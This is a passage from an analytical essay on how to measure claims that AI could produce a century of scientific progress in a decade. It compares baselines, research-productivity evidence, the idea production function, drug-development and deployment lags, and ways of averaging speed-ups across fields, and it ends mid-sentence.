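The compression factor compares the AI period with a baseline rate, but "the rate before AI" can mean three things. The last-century baseline is the average speed of progress over the past hundred years. The pre-AI baseline is the speed in the last few years before AI made a noticeable difference. The human-only baseline can't be observed, because it is the progress people would have made over the next hundred years without AI.

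### Who uses which baseline

Amodei compares AI with what human biologists "would have achieved", which implies the human-only baseline. But he calculates with the pre-AI baseline, multiplying the present rate of about one major discovery a year by ten. The two baselines differ if unaided biologists would have slowed down. Suppose their rate would have fallen linearly, from one discovery a year now to one every two years a century from now. They would have made 75 discoveries in that century, and AI working at ten times today's rate would make them in seven and a half years.

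Grace and colleagues also used the pre-AI baseline in their survey, asking whether progress would become ten times faster than before the feedback loop.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the last-century baseline in its main text, but in their model MacAskill and Moorhouse project it forward. They assume that without AI the number of researchers would keep growing 4% a year, as it roughly has since 1930, and that this would keep TFP growing 1.25% a year. At 4% a year, research effort rises about 50-fold in a century. They estimate that there are roughly ten million researchers now, so the world would need the equivalent of 500 million by 2125. If that is unrealistic, the human-only baseline is lower than the last-century one, by an amount that depends on how quickly research gets harder.

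### How fast research productivity has fallen

The best-known evidence is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ research effort.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of male graduates. A laboratory that spends $200 million when graduates earn $100,000 counts as 2,000 "effective researchers". Without this step, research productivity would seem to fall whenever wages rose.

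Their clearest case is computer chips. Transistor density has doubled about every two years since 1971, which they treat as steady growth of 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort by chip companies and the makers of their equipment rose 18-fold. Each effective researcher therefore contributes one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971.

The details of this and the other cases come from the working-paper version, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017):

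| Case | What counts as progress | What counts as effort | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971-2014 | Growth in transistor density | Research spending of 41 companies | 6.8% |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Growth in yields | Spending on breeding and crop protection | About 5% |
| Cancer and heart disease | Years of life saved by falling death rates | Papers and clinical trials on the disease | About 5% |
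| Listed US companies | Growth in sales, market value, staff or revenue per worker | The company's research spending | About 10% |
| Whole US economy, 1930s to 2000s | TFP growth | Investment in intellectual property | 5.1% |

For the economy as a whole, research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of that fall came from a 23-fold rise in research effort, which did not speed up growth. The rest came from a slowdown in TFP growth of less than a factor of two.

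Bloom and colleagues needed to measure research productivity both in individual cases and across the whole economy because either measure could mislead on its own. If companies keep adding new products, the economy could need ever more researchers even if the number per product stays the same and no product gets harder to improve. Conversely, old products might get harder to improve while new ones make up for it. Research productivity fell at both levels, so neither possibility can justify the claim that it has been constant.

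The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. For chips it ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending is counted. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The measure for the whole economy includes spending on films, music and books, and leaves out foreign research that Americans benefit from. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the company figures are the weakest, and those figures show a fall at about 85% of companies.

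Press coverage made the fall in research productivity sound even larger. A Stanford release, *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), stated that the same economic growth would now take 15 times as many researchers as thirty years earlier. That figure roughly matches the sample of companies, but research productivity in the whole economy fell only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s.

### Harder by what measure?

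Bloom and colleagues count ideas in proportional units, so that each new idea raises productivity by the same percentage. They call this a convenient definition and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The same history looks different when progress is measured in absolute amounts. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips are now about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, and asks why we should be surprised that doubling the density of such a chip takes more researchers than doubling the original's. A doubling today adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first one did. There are 18 times as many researchers, so each adds nearly two million times as many.

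This objection works well for chips but not for the economy as a whole. Philippon's evidence suggests that US TFP has risen by about the same amount each year since the 1930s. Research effort rose 23-fold in that time, so research productivity has fallen about 23-fold even when we measure progress in absolute amounts rather than percentages.

### Are researchers getting worse?

Research could also look harder because the average researcher has become less able. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the number of American researchers grew sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and that their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the most able people became researchers first, this expansion must have lowered average ability. The paper estimates that it fell by about 49%.

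They infer ability from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to leaving are less able than the rest. Earnings also became more unequal as more people went to college, which we would expect if colleges were admitting people with a wider range of ability. Most of the 49% comes from the growth of college education.

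Ekerdt and Wu argue that dividing research spending by wages doesn't correct for this, as Bloom and colleagues thought it did, because the average wage falls along with average ability. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million on 100 researchers who earn $100,000 each, and later spends the same amount on 200 researchers who are half as able and earn half as much. It is buying the same amount of research, but dividing by the average wage makes its effort appear to double. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they divided by GDP per person instead of graduates' wages, so the problem may be smaller in practice than in this example.

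An appendix to the newer version, Ekerdt and Wu's *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2026), adds evidence from patents. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s did at a comparable stage of their careers. Ekerdt and Wu note that the newer inventors might be less able or less experienced, and the data can't be used to tell which.

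This has a mixed effect on the baseline. Once the share of people in research stops rising, average ability stops falling, so research would get harder more slowly than the past suggests. But research effort then grows only as fast as the population.

### Ideas or growth?

Bloom and colleagues measure the growth that follows from research, so the problem may be in turning ideas into growth rather than in finding them. Teresa Fort and her co-authors separate the two steps in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, using 45 years of data on the patents of all US companies. Patents per unit of research have risen, and the link between a company's patents and its productivity growth has been fairly steady. If patents are a good measure of ideas, growth must have slowed for some reason other than ideas becoming harder to find.

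That assumption is questionable, since companies can file more patents without inventing more. The steady link between patents and productivity gives it some support, because growing numbers of trivial patents should have weakened that link.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) find that a company's research now raises its own output by more than it used to. But its rivals' research has also become more effective, so each company's discoveries become obsolete sooner. The paper suggests this faster obsolescence may be one thing that has gone wrong. The Census Bureau's version covers US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018.

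This could hold back growth even if a company stays as good at finding ideas. Suppose it adds 20 units of useful knowledge a year. If a tenth of its knowledge becomes obsolete each year, its stock settles at 200 units. If that share rises to a fifth, the stock falls to 100, and the company has half as many ideas in use. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, suggests a related possibility, that ideas have become harder to sell.

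These findings affect the choice of baseline. If ideas have become harder to find, unaided scientists would make fewer discoveries per researcher over the next century. If the problem is only that companies struggle to turn ideas into growth, the human-only baseline could be low for TFP but not for discoveries.

### The idea production function

To forecast what humans would have done alone, economists use an equation called the idea production function:

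growth = *a* × effort^λ × level^(−β).

Here growth is the yearly growth rate of technology, level is how advanced technology already is, and *a* is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the growth rate rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by only 1.68 (2^0.75), because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

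The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder research gets as technology advances, which is called the "fishing out" effect. If β is 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to about a fifth of what it was (2^−2.4 ≈ 0.19) unless research effort increases.

Growth is steady when the extra effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, which happens when

growth = λ × growth of effort ÷ β.

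MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = ¾ and β = 2.4. With effort growing 4% a year, their baseline rate is 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

We can't use the historical record to estimate the two exponents separately, because effort and technology rose together. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β for the whole economy is 3.1 if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is ¾. They use λ = 1 for their main results, mostly because they think their measure of effort already gives less weight to less able researchers, but they say there is no consensus on the right value.

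MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite Ekerdt and Wu as evidence that λ is closer to 1, but Ekerdt and Wu explicitly distinguish a fall in researchers' ability from a λ below 1. Duplication continues for as long as the number of researchers grows, while the fall in ability ends when researchers' share of the workforce stops rising. Ekerdt and Wu's finding lowers the estimate of β.

### A century of humans working alone

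If effort stays constant, growth slows every year, because technology keeps advancing and β keeps making the next step harder. The level after *t* years, relative to today, is

(1 + β × *g* × *t*)^(1/β),

where *g* is today's growth rate. US TFP grew 0.8% in 2025. With β = 2.4, a century of constant effort gives (1 + 2.4 × 0.008 × 100)^(1/2.4) ≈ 1.56. TFP would rise 56%, and by the end it would be growing only 0.27% a year.

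| Baseline | TFP after a century | Yearly growth needed to fit that into ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Last century: 1.25% a year | 3.5-fold | 13.2% |
| Pre-AI: 0.8% a year | 2.2-fold | 8.3% |
| Human-only, constant effort | 1.6-fold | 4.6% |
| Human-only, effort grows 1% a year | 1.8-fold | 5.8% |
| Human-only, effort grows 4% a year | 2.9-fold | 11.4% |

The compression factor is therefore highest if we assume that human research effort would have stopped growing. If AI raised TFP 1.56-fold in a decade, the factor would be 10 on that assumption, 5.6 relative to the pre-AI rate, and 3.6 relative to the last century's rate.

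The human-only baseline would be higher than the pre-AI one, though, if human research effort grew by more than about 2.6% a year, because growth would then rise from its present 0.8%. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that population growth, which ultimately limits growth in the number of researchers, is only about 1% a year and falling. Effort can grow faster than the population for a while, as it has since 1930, but not indefinitely, because the share of people in research can't keep rising.

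The pre-AI baseline also depends on the years we choose. Growth of 0.5% a year, as in 2005-2022, gives a 1.6-fold rise in a century, while growth of 1.0%, as in 2019-2025, gives a 2.7-fold rise. The last-century baseline is the least sensitive to such choices, so it is the best one for a public test. The human-only baseline is closer to what people mean when they credit AI with the extra progress, but it requires a forecast. Anyone using it should publish their assumptions about effort and β before the decade begins, because once AI does much of the research, there will be no unaided scientists to check the forecast against.

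### The 600-fold calculation

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function to estimate how much research effort a century in a decade would take. Their answer is a factor of 600 or more:

1. Progress has to go ten times as fast, so TFP must grow 12.5% a year instead of 1.25%.
2. With λ = ¾, a tenfold jump in growth takes 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5 times as much effort, straight away.
3. Technology then advances ten times as fast, so research also gets harder ten times as fast. To keep up, effort must grow 40% a year instead of 4%.
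4. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort 29-fold (1.4¹⁰), and 21.5 × 29 ≈ 620.

The increase in step 4 is too small. At the end of the decade, technology is at the level that humans would have reached after a century. Their effort would have grown about 50-fold (1.04¹⁰⁰) by then, not 29-fold.

We can avoid it by working out the effort needed at the end of the decade directly:

effort needed = (10 × rise in technology^β)^(1/λ).

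With a 3.46-fold rise in technology, β = 2.4 and λ = ¾, this is (10 × 19.7)^(4/3) ≈ 1,150.

An instant 21.5-fold jump is also unrealistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if effort rose smoothly, it would have to grow around 100% a year, or about 1,000-fold over the decade. Solving the equation in continuous time gives about 120% a year, or 2,700-fold. None of this changes their conclusion, because even their conservative scenario has effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

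### Other plausible values

Economists disagree widely about β, and Ekerdt and Wu list several published estimates. The table applies the direct formula to some of them, still aiming for a 3.46-fold rise in technology:

| Source of the values | λ | β | Effort needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | ¾ | 2.4 | 1,150-fold |
| Bloom and colleagues, no duplication | 1 | 3.1 | 470-fold |
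| Heavy duplication, β adjusted to match | ½ | 1.7 | 6,800-fold |
| Jones in 2002, middle value | 1 | 5 | 5,000-fold |
| Ekerdt and Wu, ignoring ability | 1 | 1.8 | 94-fold |
| Ekerdt and Wu, allowing for ability | 1 | about 1.0 | 35-fold |
| Peters in 2019 | 1 | 0.12 | 12-fold |

Ekerdt and Wu find that allowing for ability makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. Predicted growth is inversely proportional to β, so this lowers β by the same factor, to 1.0. Michael Peters bases his estimate on very different evidence, the arrival of people expelled to Germany after the Second World War.

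Every row is far below ten million. Jones also considered a β of 20, which would require a 600-billion-fold increase, but that is an outlier.

A more serious worry is that economists estimate λ from decades when research effort grew about 4% a year, whereas in the conservative scenario it grows fivefold every year. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to be worse when effort rises suddenly. If λ were only ¼, with β at 1, effort would need to grow about 1.4 million-fold. The conservative scenario would still be enough, but with much less to spare.

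The effort required also depends heavily on the baseline. If we keep MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponents but start from today's 0.8% growth, matching the last century's rate takes about 2,100 times today's effort. Matching a century at the pre-AI rate takes about 280 times, and matching what humans would have done with constant effort takes about 40 times.

### What the formula leaves out

The "level" in this formula is the level of TFP, measured so that each idea adds a constant percentage. The calculation therefore gives the effort needed to raise TFP 3.5-fold. Calculating the effort needed for 100 major discoveries in biology or a hundred years' worth of theorems would require separate values of λ and β.

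The basic formula also assumes that thinking is the only input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version that gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and laboratories, equipment and physical work a weight of 0.3, based on the share of research budgets spent on labour. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, the 1,150-fold increase becomes 1,150^(1/0.7), or about 23,000-fold. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase. Both are well within their projections, but this version assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. If some experiments are indispensable, extra thinking may eventually achieve almost nothing.

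They discuss a harsher possibility in a footnote, crediting the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers might first take on the work that is easy to divide, leaving only work that has to happen in sequence. Growth would then rise with the logarithm of effort, much as in Rescher's law. Starting from the same λ of ¾, a ten-million-fold increase in effort would raise growth only about 13-fold, even with no fishing out. A tenfold increase in growth would take about 160,000 times as much effort.

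If we add fishing out back in and keep β at 2.4, effort would have to rise by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰ for the claim to hold. Economists would have to re-estimate β for this version, and the new value might be lower. But MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under these assumptions their case "no longer seems clear".

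## Should discovery and deployed technology be counted separately?

Whichever baseline we choose, we must also decide when to count an advance. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen point, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. The advance counts in 2012 if we go by discovery, but in 2023 or later if we go by treatment, since most patients who could benefit have still not received it. Over a ten-year window, this choice can change the compression factor from 10 to 1.

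### How long the lag is in medicine

Researchers have studied the deployment lag most closely in medicine. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and three co-authors published a well-known estimate in 2008, which Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes at length. They took treatments that at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had claimed to be effective between 1990 and 2004, and found the earliest paper or patent on how to prepare, isolate or synthesise each one. The median gap between that paper or patent and the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 14 to 44 years.

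That median combines two groups. The median was 44 years for treatments that later research contradicted or found to be weaker than claimed, and 16.5 years, with a range from 4 to 50, for those that held up. Many of the failures were old substances such as vitamin E, for which observational studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large benefits. A treatment that doesn't work isn't progress, so 16.5 years is the better figure for testing the compression claim.

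Even this figure covers only the successes. An earlier study followed 101 very promising claims published in major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983. By 2003, five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was in extensive use. The other 96 had no lag to measure, so any average lag leaves them out.

People more often quote a lag of 17 years. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on lags in health research and traced the number to three estimates of different things. Balas and Boren added up the average lengths of the stages from original research to use in practice and got 17 years, but one stage had taken anywhere from 6 to 13 years, which makes the total 17 to 23. Jonathan Grant and two colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations, which spanned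 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the other three. Wratschko gave 17 years only as the upper limit of the time from discovering a drug to selling it.

Morris and colleagues suggest a reason why these estimates agree. Citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, which puts a ceiling on the lags that anyone can measure. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that 17 is the right number. The studies in their review give very different answers depending on where the clock starts and stops:

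| Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical lag in years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests in people | US approval | 7.5 | None given |
| Chemical synthesis | US approval | 11.5 | None given |
| Discovery of the drug | Sale | 12 | 10-17 |
| Research that made the drug possible | Sale | 28 | 11-67 |
| Publication | UK clinical guideline | 8 | 0-49 |
| Original research | Use in practice | 17 | None given |

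Only the last row ends with doctors using the result. Approval and guidelines are easier to date, but some patients wait years for a treatment after a guideline appears, while others get it before one is written.

### Drug development today

The trade association BIO and two data companies estimated that drugs in 2011-2020 took an average of 10.5 years to go from first trial to approval. Testing for safety in phase I took 2.3 years, the first tests of whether the drug works took 3.6, the large confirmatory trials of phase III took 3.3, and the regulator's review took 1.3. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues had estimated the total at 8.2 years in 1991 and 7.5 in 2003. The samples and methods differ, so we can't conclude that development has slowed, but there is no sign in these figures that it has sped up. *Lost in Translation*, a post on the company blog of Cell Guidance Systems, gives a median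 of 22 years from the discovery of a drug's biological target to approval, for drugs approved between 1999 and 2013.

Amodei thinks trials take so long mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. If AI designs drugs that work very well, trials could be much shorter.

Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, answers that he is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. For example, researchers have an unusually reliable animal model of osteoporosis, so 83.7% of phase III trials for the disease succeed, compared with 57.8% for drugs in general. But those trials still enrol 10,000-16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough bones to break. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, because the trials cost $500 million to $1 billion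 each.

Amodei's point holds better where the outcome comes quickly and the benefit is large. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the effect is overwhelming, but she doesn't think this can shorten development in general. Researchers could also measure an earlier sign of benefit, such as bone density instead of fractures. Getting bone density accepted as a substitute took 12 years, mostly because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay for the work.

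A higher success rate would still greatly increase the count. About one in ten drugs that enter trials now wins approval, as Teslo notes. Suppose approval takes ten years. If AI raised the success rate to a hypothetical 80%, patients would get eight times as many drugs but would still wait ten years for them. Better drug design can therefore produce a very large compression factor that doesn't show up until the decade is over.

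### mRNA vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of a short lag. Early in the pandemic, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined whether the usual 17 years from research to use could shrink to 17 months. By Amodei's count, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

The trials were fast partly because the virus was widespread. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and recorded 170 cases of COVID-19 within four months, nearly all in the placebo group. Fractures don't occur that quickly in an osteoporosis trial, however good the drug is. Governments also paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived.

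The nine months also leave out most of the science. In 1990, researchers got mice to make a protein by injecting them with mRNA, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify mRNA so that it provokes less inflammation. Counting from those dates gives a lag of 30 or 15 years, which is fairly typical of the table above. The pandemic shortened the last stage for a technology that was nearly ready. A discovery that AI makes in the first year of the decade would also have to go through the earlier stages, although AI may shorten some of them.

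### Outside medicine

In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag varied a lot between technologies and countries, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

The lag from research to productivity is also long. James Adams (1990) used counts of academic articles to measure the scientific knowledge available to each manufacturing industry, and found that new research took roughly 20 years to affect productivity. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied changes in the US government's research budgets since the Second World War, and found that business productivity rose after Congress increased funding for civilian research, but only in the long run.

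Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) measured the distance between papers and patents in citations rather than years. They linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million papers. A paper that a patent cites is one step away, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. About 80% of papers cited by other papers connect to a patent, usually in two to four steps. This suggests that most research of any influence contributes something to technology, but usually through other research, and each step takes time.

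The lag between discovery and deployed technology may be getting shorter. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts 14 years from the breakthrough to the first usable product for electricity, but only six for computing and for AI. The time from there to a mass standard has stayed at about four years. These figures depend heavily on the choice of dates. The paper dates computing from the microprocessor in 1971, although people had been using computers since the 1940s, and AI from an image-recognition system in 2012, although researchers had worked on neural networks for decades.

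Adoption figures raise a similar problem, because counting users gives a much shorter lag than counting hours. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI, reports that AI took two years to reach the adoption rates that the internet reached in around five. But according to slides by the computer scientist Narayanan, 40% of US adults were using generative AI when it accounted for only 0.5-3.5% of working hours.

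### A tenfold speed-up with a 17-year lag

Suppose that each discovery comes into use after 17 years, and that from year 0 on, AI makes discovery ten times as fast. By year 10, scientists have made a century's worth of discoveries. But all the technology that came into use during the decade rests on discoveries from before year 0, so it arrived at the normal rate. The compression factor is 10 for discoveries and 1 for technology in use. The extra technology begins to arrive in year 17.

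If AI also halves the lag for new discoveries, to 8.5 years, their first gains come into use halfway through the ninth year. In the remaining year and a half, they supply 15 years' worth of technology, in addition to the ordinary ten years' worth that older discoveries supply over the decade. The total is 25 years' worth, or 2.5 times the ordinary amount.

In general, if new discoveries take *L* years to come into use and *L* is ten or less, the decade brings 10 + 10 × (10 − *L*) years' worth of technology. Dividing by ten gives

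compression factor in use = 11 − *L*.

| Lag for new discoveries | Factor for discoveries | Factor for technology in use |
|---|---|---|
| 17 years | 10 | 1 |
| 8.5 years | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 years | 10 | 6 |
| 1 year | 10 | 10 |

If AI halved the lag for older discoveries too, all 17 years' worth that were waiting at year 0 would come into use within eight and a half years. The decade's total would rise from 25 years' worth to 32, or 3.2 times the normal rate. The extra seven years' worth would be a one-off gain, from discoveries that scientists had made without AI.

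The result also depends on how the lags are distributed, not just on their average. Suppose that a quarter of discoveries take 5 years to come into use, half take 17 and a quarter take 29. The average is still 17, but the quickest quarter arrives at ten times its normal rate from year 5. The decade then brings about 21 years' worth of technology, compared with ten if every discovery took 17 years. Software would presumably be in the quickest quarter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI coding assistants became widespread among developers within one to four years, while medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs three to five more years before wide use.

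### The case for counting knowledge

The best argument for counting an advance when scientists establish it is that the compression claim is about the speed of science, and technology in use mostly reflects older science. With a 17-year lag, the drugs that doctors start using between 2030 and 2040 come from discoveries made between 2013 and 2023, so we can't use them to judge what AI did for science in the 2030s.

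Deployment also depends on things that have little to do with science. Amodei's examples are nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked but had much less effect than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears. If a government banned a new vaccine, a count of deployed technology would fall even though biologists knew as much as before.

A discovery can be important even if its effects take a long time to appear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. A count of deployed technology in 1890 would have missed electricity's importance.

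### The case for counting use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make the best-known case for the other view in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish the invention of a technology from innovation, which turns it into useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

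In a later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Their thesis is about AI itself, but the reasoning applies equally to a drug that AI discovers, which can't save anyone until it leaves the laboratory.

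A longer delay also lowers the estimated return on the same discoveries. One study in Morris and colleagues' review, on British research into heart disease, assumed a lag of 17 years and found a return of 9% a year from the health gains alone. With a lag of 10 years the return would have been 13%, and with 25 years it would have been 6%.

Another argument is that we often learn whether a discovery is real only by using it. Most of the 101 promising claims from 1979-1983 never became treatments, but a count of discoveries in 1983 might have included all of them. Narayanan also argues that adoption limits the speed of innovation, because developers need experience from real use to improve a product, as they did with self-driving cars. Teslo describes the same dependence in medicine, where AI systems need data from human trials to design better drugs. If they are right, slow deployment will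 eventually slow discovery too.

Some people reply that very capable AI could remove many of these delays by adapting itself to each organisation and solving its own deployment problems. This may well be true of software, but it is less convincing for a trial that has to wait for fractures to occur. We don't need to settle the question to measure progress, because if AI does shorten the lag, the count of technology in use will rise towards the count of discoveries.

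### What the two claims require

Measuring Amodei's claim requires separate counts of discoveries and deployed technology. His argument is about the rate of discovery, but many of the results he lists require people to use what scientists discover. For example, he thinks cancer deaths and new cases could each fall by 95% or more, which can't happen unless most patients get the treatments. Worldwide use can come later, although he guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in 5-10 years.

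By the formula above, a century of treatments in a decade requires an average lag of about one year. The one-year trials Amodei hopes for would take up that whole year, and researchers must first turn a tool like CRISPR into a drug. For CRISPR, the whole process took 11 years. His prediction therefore depends on AI speeding up drug development before trials about as much as the trials themselves, and he says much less about that stage. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) predicts slower progress than he does because it considers institutional and legal constraints more binding. Counting discoveries and deployed technology separately would show whether such a disagreement was about discovery or about what comes after it.

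MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is harder to classify because it covers both knowledge and its use. Many of the dangers that worry them require more than a discovery but less than widespread deployment, since one government with a new weapon is enough to cause a crisis.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last century replayed in a decade, with the lags compressed too, so that about 200 days separate the discovery of fission from the first atomic bomb test instead of six and a half years. Yet the paper also expects human decisions, institutions and drug trials to speed up much less than research. The claim of a century of progress in a decade is therefore most defensible for knowledge and working technology. Extending it to technology in wide use would need a separate argument.

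### Reporting two figures

The simplest solution is to report two compression factors, each with its own baseline. The *knowledge figure* would count an advance when it passes its field's normal test, such as a checked proof or a successful replication. The *use figure* would count a technology when it reaches a level of use fixed in advance, such as half of eligible patients in a named group of countries. Reporting 10 for knowledge and 1 for use is much more informative than reporting their average of 5.5, which describes neither.

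The same advance can appear in both the discovery count and the use count, so nobody should add them together. It can also appear in the use count first. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years without evidence that it worked. A technology like that should enter the use count only after somebody shows that it works.

We could keep two headline figures, although Narayanan and Kapoor have three stages, and separately record the date of approval or first sale for each technology. This would show where the delays occur, a question that *How long does biomedical research take?* says earlier research has largely neglected. We should also record the date of the discovery behind each technology, to separate the backlog of older discoveries from the results of faster science.

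A deployment lag calculated from the records at the end of the decade has to include the discoveries that are still waiting to come into use. A discovery from the AI decade can come into use before the decade ends only if its lag is under ten years. In the example with lags of 5, 17 and 29 years, the finished cases would all have taken 5 years, so counting only those would make it look as if AI had cut the lag by 70% when the lag hadn't changed.

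## How can fast and slow fields be combined into one number?

Figures for knowledge and for use would each have to cover many fields, and AI will probably not speed them all up equally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest gains in fields where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. To combine the fields into one compression factor, we have to decide how much weight to give each one and how far fast progress in one can make up for slow progress in another.

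Suppose, using invented numbers, that for ten years mathematics moves 50 times as fast as before, biomedicine 4 times as fast, and experimental physics at its old pace (a factor of 1). The simple average is (50 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 18, well above the claimed tenfold speedup.

### How much should each field count?

The simple average gives every field the same weight, so the result depends on how we divide science into fields. If we count pure and applied mathematics separately, at 50 each, the average rises to 26. If we split experimental physics in two instead, it falls to 14.

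We could weight fields by research spending. American universities spend more than half of their research money on the life sciences and only about 1% on mathematics and statistics. With roughly similar weights, say 2% for mathematics, 93% for biomedicine and 5% for physics, the average drops from 18 to 4.8. Mathematics would need a weight of about 13% to raise the average to 10. But spending measures what research costs, and mathematics costs less because mathematicians don't need laboratories.

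Weighting fields by their number of researchers instead of their spending would give mathematics more weight, because it leaves out the cost of equipment. This becomes difficult once AI does much of the research, because there is no agreed way to convert AI agents into an equivalent number of mathematicians.

Weighting fields by economic value, as TFP does, would give almost no weight to pure mathematics. Weighting them by health value would give nearly all the weight to biomedicine, so the combined factor would be close to 4.

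Expert judgement is the only method that can give weight to knowledge for its own sake. But experts may overrate their own field, and asking them which of two discoveries was better, as Collison and Nielsen did, doesn't produce weights. We would have to ask experts about trade-offs, such as how many ordinary years of progress in physics they would give up for one in biomedicine.

### Weights from before or after the change

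Statisticians face the same problem when they measure inflation. They combine many price changes into one index number, using a basket of goods to decide how much each change counts. They can use the basket people bought before prices changed or the one people bought afterwards, and the two give different results.

Suppose an ordinary year's progress in each of our three fields is worth $100 million before the decade. By the end, theorems are so plentiful that an ordinary year's worth of mathematics is worth only $2 million. The same amount of biomedicine is worth $50 million, and physics is still worth $100 million. At the old values, yearly progress has risen from $300 million to $5.5 billion, or 18-fold. At the new values, it has risen from $152 million to $400 million, or 2.6-fold.

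Values do shift like this in practice. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, point out that computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that total spending on it fell relative to everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of farming, which became hugely more productive and shrank to less than 1% of US output. In this general pattern, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, industries that improve quickly tend to become a smaller part of the economy, while slow ones, such as nursing, take up more of it.

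Old weights therefore make progress look faster in a decade when a few fields advance much faster than the rest. But we can fix them before the decade starts, so nobody can choose them to suit the result. New weights show which kinds of progress people still want more of, but we can't know them in advance. Many statisticians take the geometric mean of the two answers (the square root of their product), which is about 7 here.

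### Three ways to average

Even when everyone agrees on the weights, there are several ways to average. With equal weights, our example gives:

| Mean | Calculation | Result | What it assumes about the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (50 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 | 18 | Perfect substitutes: extra speed in one field makes up for lost speed in another at a fixed rate |
| Geometric | (50 × 4 × 1)^(1/3) | 5.8 | Partial substitutes: doubling the speed of any field counts the same, however fast it already is |
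| Harmonic | 3 ÷ (1/50 + 1/4 + 1/1) | 2.4 | Complements: the slow fields hold back the total |

Only the arithmetic mean meets a tenfold claim.

The arithmetic mean is right if researchers in each field work for ten years and we add up what they find. The harmonic mean is right if a project needs equal amounts of work from each field, one after another. For example, a project that once took a year of mathematics, a year of biomedicine and a year of experimental physics would take 0.02 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.27 years at the new speeds instead of 3, so it would go 2.4 times as fast. Making the mathematics instantaneous would save only another week, because the other two stages would take just as long. Computer scientists call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law.

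All three means are cases of one formula:

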